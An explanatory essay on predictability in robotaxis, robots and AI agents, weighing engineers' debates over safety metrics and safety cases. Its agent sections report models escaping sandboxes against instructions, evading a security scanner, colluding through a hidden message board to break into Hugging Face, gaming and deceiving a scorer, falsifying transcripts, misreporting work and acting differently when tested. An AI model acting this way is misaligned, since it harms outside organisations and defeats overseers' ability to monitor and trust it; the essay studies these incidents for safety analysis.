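Shared software can spread errors through a fleet as quickly as improvements. The August release put its defect in every car within weeks, and each later update could do the same. Engineers can limit the damage by updating a few cars first, as Waymo did in November, but this works best for errors that happen often. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week, and an update adds a fault that causes one violation per million miles. If 5% of the cars test the update for a week, they drive 100,000 miles, and the chance that the fault causes even one violation is about 10%. Once every car has the update, the fault causes two violations a week on average.

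Testing on the same few cars for ten weeks would raise the chance of catching the fault to about 63%. But if the update fixes a known danger, the other 95% of the fleet would go without the repair for those ten weeks. Engineers can more easily justify the longer trial when an update only makes a car smoother or faster, since waiting for it puts nobody at risk.

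## Do software agents show the same gap between instruction and behaviour?

A software agent acts through a computer instead of through wheels or motors. Most current agents are large language models connected to tools, so they can run commands, edit files and call other programs for hours or days without a person approving each step. Developers usually train and test agents in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what they can reach, much as a cage limits a welding arm. The worst incidents of 2026 happened when agents got out of their sandboxes, so they were failures of predictability within limits.

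### Disobeying an instruction that somebody did write down

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that the company designed to work on hard problems for very long periods. In one test, the model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The sandbox should have blocked the upload, but the model searched for about an hour, found a weakness and posted its results. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

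This somewhat resembles the case of the Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway lanes because the software ranked its goals badly, but OpenAI had stated the restriction explicitly. Conventional software executes a rule as written, even a bad one, whereas an agent receives its instructions as text and a learned component determines how much each one counts. Designers can therefore close the semantic gap in the written instructions and still get behaviour they prohibited. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them specifically to remember helped.

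In another failure, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its task. When a security scanner blocked it, it worked around the scanner and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI points out that each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence has a result nobody would have approved. A robot arm's small errors also add up over many steps, but the model may complete every step successfully.

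OpenAI paused internal use, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can halt it. In a replay of a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. In one of these, the model issued a command to kill every process on its machine that it had permission to kill. Nothing happened because the command timed out, so a rating based on that outcome would understate the danger.

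OpenAI published this account on July 20, 2026, and said it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access several weeks earlier. The same day, its investigators connected agents from one of its evaluations to a break-in at another company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they instead left messages for one another through a shared internal service, reached the internet, and from July 11 broke into Hugging Face's servers.

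METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research jointly investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the message board, about 700 agents that joined the attack, and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most apparently never found the board. Some of those that found it refused to take part.

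Robotics engineers would recognise several of the explanations. The test measured something other than what OpenAI intended, as with the badly designed driving rewards described earlier. OpenAI found that in one of the training runs that produced the main model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and that training reinforced this behaviour.

The agents reasoned about their score in a way that no robot arm does. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the benchmark's published paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they spent days trying to fool that check, which OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include. Because the agents were pursuing a mistaken idea of the score, an engineer who examined only the real scorer would have found nothing in it that rewarded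 an attack on Hugging Face. Early accounts, including Fortune (2026), described the attack as a search for answers. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted information about the scorer, which fits better with OpenAI's finding that most of them already had the right flag.

The 898 tasks also included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR explains that some were impossible because the benchmark's developers hadn't realised that the weakness in question couldn't be exploited. This is close to a specification insufficiency, since the designers hadn't properly provided for tasks that can't be done. OpenAI now rewards agents for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping.

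Finally, OpenAI had left out protections that it used elsewhere. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software made the models up to 100 times less likely, or even less likely, to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The agents therefore behaved worse in the test than in ordinary use, which is the opposite of what happened in the robot tests. OpenAI also had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but didn't run them on this evaluation. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, though OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing what this attack looked like.

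As at Uber, nobody acted on the available information. In late May, one internal team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't realise what this meant, and the evaluations resumed.

METR's investigation was more independent than the reports Cruise commissioned, but less so than an NTSB inquiry. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from free use of the models. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, although METR says the removals didn't affect its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI's remedies were outside the investigation's scope, but The Decoder, a technology news site,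 reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the cause.

### An agent that doesn't stop to ask

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and sometimes misreported what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

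The model had also become better at finishing its work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain finds it hard to balance keeping an agent within its permissions with letting it push through obstacles. Uber faced a similar choice when it delayed braking to avoid false alarms. An agent that asks about every obstacle is of little use, and a person who has approved 99 harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it.

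Jain's trade-off doesn't explain why this version is worse than the previous one. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause while continuing to train the same underlying model. But unlike Waymo with the school buses, OpenAI caught the problem in testing, before customers had the model.

### What is new about agents

Engineers can calculate how far a robot arm must stay from a person because its motors limit what it can do. A general-purpose software agent can run almost any program it can write, and nobody has a formula for how close it is to taking an unauthorised action. Whether copying a file is harmless depends on whose file it is and who will see the copy.

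Developers can also run thousands of copies of an agent at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent in 10,000 starts an unauthorised message board. A trial with 100 agents would reveal this only about 1% of the time. With 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one does it is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{20{,}000} \approx 86\%,$$

and one is enough if the others can find its messages. On the real board, more than 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message. Robotaxis share software too, but a car that drives into a flood doesn't persuade the others to follow.

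An agent may also recognise that somebody is testing it. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in them, but oversteps its permissions in 2% of the situations it takes to be real. Testers will measure a rate of $0.1 \times 2\% = 0.2\%$, a tenth of the rate in use. More tests of the same kind would only make them more confident in the wrong number. This undermines predictability on average in a way that doesn't happen with a robot arm, which does badly under new lighting whether or not anyone is testing it.

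The agents in the Hugging Face attack reasoned about being tested, and this made them behave worse. The attack doesn't show how often other models behave better for the same reason. In its September training guidelines, OpenAI tells developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

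### Where the comparison with robots fails

Engineers can multiply the failure probabilities of independent protections around a welding arm because the arm doesn't look for gaps in its cage. This no longer works when a machine keeps searching until it finds a weakness in each protection. *Rogue AI threat* (IANS, 2026) reports that OpenAI now requires its limits on agents to hold even when an agent makes sustained attempts to get past them. Security engineers think about human attackers in the same way, but robot safety standards mostly don't require protections to withstand such attempts.

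OpenAI tested its new limits by having teams of its own agents try to break out. They found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI fixed the flaws in its own systems and resumed training its most capable models on October 1. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review by METR and Redwood had found further weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

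In other ways agents are easier to control than robots. Stopping a program can't make it fall on someone, as stopping a humanoid might. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. By Bainbridge's reasoning, this works only for failures that develop slowly. The Hugging Face attack took days, so a pause within half an hour would have been soon enough, but agents that already had the access they needed could do a lot of damage in that time. OpenAI eventually aims to shut agents down automatically in severe cases.

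Unlike robotaxi vision software, agents also leave a written record of their reasoning. This record is useful evidence but not wholly reliable. The agents looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

Crash rates have no good equivalent for agents. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* mentions more than 50 instances in which agents posted users' images to photo-sharing sites. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also disclosed unintended actions against outside organisations. Like Tesla's crash counts, these figures lack a measure of exposure. It isn't obvious what should replace miles driven for agents,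 since a five-minute task and a five-day one offer very different opportunities for harm.

Software agents and physical machines are also starting to merge. In Hickok's tests, a language model wrote the code that moved a robot arm. A robot of this kind could hurt someone by carrying out an agent's unexpected plan.

### What the engineers concluded

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, so concern about the speed of development extends well beyond a few dissenters. But people who disagreed had no reason to sign, so the letter, like several of the surveys of engineers, can't be used to estimate what share of the profession agrees.

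In September OpenAI proposed that companies write a safety case before each large reinforcement-learning run. According to IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the safety case, any of whom could veto the run, and training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

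The proposal covers only training, whereas *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments about deployment. An argument that a training run won't harm outsiders is little evidence of what the finished model will do in a customer's email account. By November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release.

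In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, welcomes the September list but doubts that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also quotes the stricter view of Sean Heelan, a security researcher, who thinks companies should train this way only if they can guarantee that they won't interfere with anyone else's systems.

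Some engineers found the public reaction excessive. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. He is right to reject talk of malice, but the cars in earlier sections weren't malicious either. OpenAI's later report also quotes agents that, in their reasoning, called the attack arguably unauthorised and then continued it.

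An anonymous OpenAI security engineer complained in September about people who told the company to simply unplug its models. The engineer said that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, which need many outside resources. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. A month later, OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models using stored copies of web pages instead of live internet access (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο*, 2026, in Greek). The change was therefore possible, though it may well have been as laborious as the engineer said.

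OpenAI's leaders have since proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing a limit. InfoCom's Greek-language report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) says the limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The second weakness is serious because the agents that drove the Hugging Face attack were the ones that reasoned for an exceptionally long time. Two models could have the same perplexity even if one gives up when its access is blocked and the other spends an hour looking for a way round the block.

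## On what do engineers disagree?

Engineers can agree about what a machine did and still disagree about whether it should stay in use. Nobody disputes that Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin. The school district asked Waymo not to drive during the hours when children get on and off the buses, and Waymo declined. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, quotes the company's reply that its cars have "12x fewer" crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. Koopman doesn't accept this as an excuse, because a person with an excellent driving record still has to stop for the bus.

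More crash data wouldn't settle that argument. Other disputes are about facts, or about what a machine must do to count as predictable.

### Judging a machine by the harm it causes

The argument for judging robotaxis by results is that human drivers would make most of the same trips if robotaxis stayed off the road. So if robotaxis hurt fewer people per mile, holding them back causes injuries they would have prevented. Waymo claims that its cars already make roads safer where they operate. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), its head, David Harkey, agrees that they are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Both claims are about how predictable the cars are on average.

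In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Waymo safety researchers Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues call it a "false choice" to pick between crash statistics and rules about single events. They describe twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it releases a new version of its driving system. One compares the car with a model of an alert, sober driver when another road user creates a conflict. Another predicts collisions per million miles from test drives, past operations and simulated variations of near misses. Others cover traffic rules, cars that get stuck, hacking, and how often engineers still discover new situations that could cause severe injuries.

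Favarò and colleagues leave out the targets for these criteria. They assess the criteria as a set because nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number, although some criteria have minimum passing scores. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a car that handled school buses badly and everything else very well would pass. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to decide when a car is ready.

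### Why Koopman wants every condition met

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that automated cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all 10,000 victims are children in school-zone crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that have just run red lights. He stresses that he doesn't expect this to happen, but uses it to argue that people must mean more by safety than a lower death toll.

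Someone who cares only about the total number of deaths could answer that banning these cars would lead to 30,000 more deaths a year. But all the deaths in the example have the same cause, so the manufacturer could presumably fix it or keep the cars away from schools. A regulator would then have better options than banning the cars or accepting them as they are.

In another of Koopman's examples, which is harder to rebut, robotaxi passengers never die but pedestrian deaths triple from their 2022 level of 7,522. Total deaths would fall from about 40,000 to 22,600 a year, but about 15,000 more pedestrians would die. A pedestrian who can't afford robotaxis would get the risk without the benefit. Waymo's figures so far show large reductions in pedestrian injuries, so for now the example is a reason to check harm to pedestrians separately from total deaths.

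Koopman concludes that a car should have to meet several conditions and get no credit for exceeding any one of them. It should cause no more harm than comparable human drivers, avoid crashes as well as a competent professional, obey traffic rules unless there is a good reason not to, put no group at substantially greater risk, and do nothing for which a person would lose their driving licence. He bases this on Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means looking for a solution that is good enough in every required respect instead of the best on a single measure.

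Each added condition can keep a life-saving machine off the road. If a fleet prevents 20 deaths a year but breaks one traffic rule too often, withdrawing it for a year means 20 more deaths. In the school-bus case, Koopman would withdraw the cars only from the situation they handle badly. He suggests that Waymo could treat every stopped school bus as if children were getting off, or avoid the buses' published stops. This works well if the company can keep the restriction narrow. The daily ban that Austin's schools asked for was much broader, so by the argument from results it might have done considerable harm.

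Koopman's factual claim is weaker than his moral one. Waymo's roughly 200 cars in Austin had 24 recorded violations, or 12 per 100 cars, while Koopman estimates the rate among human drivers at about 1%. But a robotaxi works most of the day. If it spends ten times as long on the road as a private car, the rates per hour on the road are nearly equal.

### A disagreement that is partly about words

Car standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. In his slides *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) calls this definition too weak and compares it to food that is merely non-toxic. He takes it to mean, in practice, that a car has no specific defect that would justify a recall. He argues that if all the cars in a city drove like average 18-year-olds, the roads could become much more dangerous without anyone finding a defect to repair.

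Favarò and colleagues use the same phrase more broadly. Their criteria include a comparison with human drivers' collision rate, so a fleet that crashed as often as 18-year-old drivers should fail if the benchmark is the average driver. Much of this dispute would disappear if both sides listed the tests they want instead of arguing about the definition.

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) separates "global" criteria, which apply to a vehicle's overall statistics, from "scenario-based" criteria, which apply to particular situations, and recommends that developers satisfy both. Koopman and Waymo's researchers could both accept that, but they would still have to settle what happens when a fleet meets the global criteria and fails the criteria for one scenario. UN and EU regulations don't help much. They take human driving as the baseline, but *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk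 in Current Automated Driving* finds it unclear how developers should deal with concerns beyond accident totals.

Koopman has a stake in the outcome. Autonomous Vehicle International notes that he originated UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, and one of his conditions is that companies follow the industry's safety standards. He also sells a book on the subject. Waymo's researchers have a more direct interest, since their employer needs permission to run its cars before it can earn money from them.

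### Arguments about what nobody has foreseen

Simon Burton and John McDermid also think an average is not enough, but they worry about what engineers don't know, whereas Koopman worries about who gets hurt. In *Closing the gaps* (2023), they observe that the parts of a complex system can interact in ways that nobody could predict from the parts alone, so some dangerous conditions will remain undiscovered when a car goes on sale. They point out that ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault, doesn't say how to set a numerical limit on the danger from such conditions.

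Some engineers conclude that developers need to make an explicit safety argument, keep checking it while the machine is in use, and build machines that can handle unexpected situations. For example, a car that slows down whenever it can't interpret its surroundings has some chance of coping with a hazard that nobody listed, while the ability to recognise floods only prepares it for floods.

*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) explains why traditional safety engineering doesn't carry over to learned systems. It relies on a person who can take over, behaviour regular enough to test, and well-defined surroundings, and a learned system on a public street may have none of these. Rueß and Burton describe such systems as "largely unpredictable". They propose reducing uncertainty as far as is reasonably possible, much as engineers already do with risk, rather than concluding that nobody should build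 them.

Sceptics can object that a written argument about unknown dangers is bound to be incomplete, and may persuade mainly the people who wrote it. Burton and McDermid largely concede this, and use the term assurance uncertainty for doubt about whether the safety argument itself is valid. A written argument still has an advantage over a crash rate, because people can test its assumptions before anyone gets hurt. Waymo had a safety case when its cars began illegally passing school buses, and Koopman says the incidents amount to its collapse. That goes too far, since one false assumption doesn't refute evidence on other matters, such as braking for pedestrians. But violations that continue after repairs are good evidence against the assumption that the company's tests catch problems it already knows about.

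Burton and McDermid develop methods for assuring safety, so they have a professional stake in the view that companies need such methods. Burton worked at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich when he wrote with Rueß, and McDermid works at the University of York.

### Leveson on reliable parts and unsafe systems

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued for decades that safety belongs to a whole system and that reliable components don't guarantee it. One of her examples is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999. The legs and the software both did what their designers expected, but most likely the legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which the software registered as a touchdown, so it shut off the engines while the craft was still well above the ground.

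Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers using her method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), start with the losses people want to avoid. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. For every command, they ask what would happen if it never came, came when it was unsafe, came too early or too late, or lasted for the wrong length of time.

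Waymo's remote assistance shows why these questions are useful. During the San Francisco power cut, staff confirmed too late that cars could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. In Austin, an assistant wrongly told a car that a school bus had no active signals. Measuring the reliability of the cameras or the radio link would not have revealed either problem. Burton and McDermid agree that analysing faults in individual components is no longer enough for such systems, and cite Leveson's method among the alternatives.

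STPA doesn't produce a rate of harm, so it can't show that a fleet is safer than human drivers. It also depends on the analysts drawing a complete diagram. If they leave out the police officer who directs traffic, they won't ask what happens when she steps out of sight. Leveson's argument therefore undermines safety claims based on component scores, but not those based on Waymo's crash record, because that record measures the cars and their staff together.

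### Whether present systems have judgement

Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and a former safety adviser to NHTSA, doubts that present AI can handle open settings. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), she argues that driving software and language models both estimate what is likely from past data, and that such estimates cannot replace judgement under uncertainty. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road may slow down because a child could follow it. Software can learn this pattern from examples, but it may have no examples of the next unusual situation.

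The best reply is that a machine doesn't have to reason like a person to drive more safely than one. Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles among people who behave oddly, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Cummings's claim is easier to test as a prediction that unfamiliar conditions will worsen a machine's performance more than a person's. Many of the robot-arm studies support that prediction, although newer systems that use general language models handle unfamiliar objects better.

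Rodney Brooks doubts that the driving record shows the machine's own judgement, because people help the cars. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes gig workers who earn around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. His later post, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, adds the agents whom passengers can call and the remote staff who can tell a car to turn left instead of right. He expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether robotaxis make a profit.

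Needing help to choose which way to turn is evidence about a car's judgement, unlike needing someone to close its door. Brooks probably overestimates how much help with decisions Waymo's cars needed in the power cut. He compares the 7,000 dark traffic lights with the number of staff, as if every light had led to a request, but Waymo says its cars request help only occasionally. The company could settle the matter by publishing how often staff make a decision that the car couldn't.

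Brooks is just as sceptical about language models. He argues that they learn which words are likely to come next, not facts about the world, and that developers will have to constrain them with other mechanisms before they are useful. This second point is close to the case for safety layers, which don't require the model inside them to be trustworthy. He says ChatGPT invented software functions the first time he used it, but he acknowledges that coding assistants have improved rapidly since then, and attributes this to their narrower purpose.

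His business fits his opinions. His company, Robust AI, makes warehouse robots that work without remote operators, and he contrasts them with Waymo's cars. Anyone nearby can grab a robot and redirect it. That is a real advantage, but it depends on the robots moving among warehouse staff rather than through city traffic.

### Whether more capable models will bring judgement

Some robotics researchers expect general-purpose models to supply the judgement that earlier machines lacked. A model trained on a vast range of text and pictures may already have learned about many everyday dangers that nobody thought to list. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care-home robot in 2036 that uses such a model to spot hazards, generate possible outcomes and choose the safest plan. If the same knowledge makes robots both useful and careful, safety should improve as models improve.

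Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, thinks robots will be part of daily life in five to ten years. His employer develops AI models for robots, so he has both inside knowledge and a reason for optimism. He could be right about the timing even if the robots turn out to be dangerous.

Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, agree that nobody can write down every common-sense danger, such as giving an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. But they call it a misconception that engineers can build a capable robot first and deal with safety afterwards. One reason is that developers mostly collect successful demonstrations, so the training data contains few examples of things going wrong, and recording more of them could put people in danger.

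A robot can also reason correctly but act badly. It may plan to pick up a bag of crisps, as its owner wanted, but crush them with its grip. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot recognises 99% of dangers and acts safely in 95% of the cases it recognises, so it handles about 94% of dangers safely. A better model that recognises 99.9% of dangers would raise this only to about 95%, because most of the failures come from the robot's movements.

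Greater ability creates its own dangers. A robot that can follow any spoken request can follow a malicious one, and each new skill gives an attacker something else to misuse. Judgement also doesn't automatically improve with skill. Among the software agents of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra became better at finishing its work while overstepping what users had authorised. This doesn't refute the optimists, because a robot that can't tell bleach from lemonade is also dangerous, and no fence or laser scanner will correct that.

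Sinha and colleagues work at four American universities and at Nvidia, which sells chips and models for robots, so they are not hostile to the technology. Burton and McDermid are more cautious. They limit their proposals to machine learning for specific tasks in a well-defined context, and say that artificial general intelligence would raise many open questions. They do not claim that engineers know how to assure the safety of the care-home robot.

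Some makers of humanoids are also cautious. Brooks quotes a Wall Street Journal story from December 2025 about an industry event where founders tried to lower expectations. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

Tan says that three years ago he would probably not have expected robots in daily life within his lifetime. Two years ago, in 2024, he said they were maybe ten years away. That would be 2034, which is within his current range of 2031 to 2036, so his forecast changed a lot between 2023 and 2024 but has hardly changed since.

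Brooks has published dated predictions since 2018, many of them in the form "no earlier than" a given date, which can fail only if the event happens sooner. For example, he predicted that no freeway lane would be reserved for driverless cars before 2021, and this counts as correct although no such lane exists. Some of his bolder forecasts were too optimistic. He predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and now considers that prediction very likely to fail.

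At least one of Brooks's sceptical forecasts looks wrong. He expected that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, but Waymo's passengers largely can now. He can defend the prediction only by saying that cars with remote helpers aren't really driverless. But this summer he decided to count Waymo's cars as driverless for another forecast, about service in 50 cities, and he should apply the same definition to both.

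Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warned that a power cut affecting traffic lights could disable hundreds of cars at once. This happened in San Francisco nearly two years later, though it caused traffic jams rather than the severe crashes they feared. They also thought robotaxi companies, which had each driven one to three million miles, might need to drive a hundred times as far to learn much about deaths. Waymo has since driven about that far, and its record on deaths remains inconclusive.

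According to Brooks, the head of one humanoid robot company expects its robots to be in 10% of American households by 2030, the boldest of the optimistic forecasts and one that can't be checked yet. That would be about 13 million robots. To reach that total from the 82,000 humanoids projected to ship worldwide in 2026, shipments would have to more than triple every year, even if every robot went to an American home. Shipments have recently grown faster than that, but from almost nothing. Brooks also says that current plans for home robots all rely on a person operating them remotely.

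### What evidence could settle

| Question | What the disagreement is about | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do robotaxis kill fewer people than human drivers do? | Facts | More miles |
| How often do remote staff supply the judgement? | Facts | Published intervention rates |
| Do more capable models make robots act more safely? | Facts | Trials that score the robot's actions, not only its answers |
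| Is a car predictable if it has a low crash rate but surprises people? | The meaning of "predictable" | Saying which sense is required |
| May a safer fleet keep breaking a rule while engineers repair it? | Acceptable risk | A decision by someone with authority to make it |

Engineers often mean different things by predictability. Waymo's public claims are about averages. Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful driver in any specific situation, which is closer to predictability in each action, at least in clear-cut cases such as a stopped school bus. Burton and McDermid want limits that hold under stated assumptions. A fleet could meet Waymo's standard and fail Koopman's even if none of them is mistaken about how the car behaves.

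Opinions differ widely about how much risk is acceptable, and crash studies can't show which is right. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 report in which Kalra and Groves argued for deploying automated cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers. They also cite 2018 findings by Liu and colleagues that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept only cars a hundred times as safe. Against a baseline of 40,000 deaths a year, these standards would allow 36,000, about 8,000 to 10,000, and 400 deaths.

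Koopman wants to count deaths per person as well as per mile. If robotaxis halved the deaths per mile but cheap rides led people to travel two and a half times as far, total deaths would rise by 25%. Some of the extra trips would be very valuable, for instance to a blind person who could now get to work alone, so a rise in deaths wouldn't prove the change was bad.

Koopman argues both about what is right and about what the public will accept. Koopman told a reader that society will judge robotaxis incident by incident, and that this isn't necessarily the best method on purely utilitarian grounds. This prediction could come true even if the public's reaction led to more deaths.

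The engineers also disagree about who should decide whether a machine is safe enough. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to eventually agree on minimum benchmarks, while Waymo's internal boards approve each release. Koopman wants other road users to have a say in the thresholds, because they bear part of the risk without choosing to ride. He and Widen add that people on the road today may bear extra risk so that later generations get safer cars. Waymo itself restricted its freeway driving in May 2026, but California imposed the freeway ban in November. Waymo also decided that its cars could keep driving near Austin's school buses.
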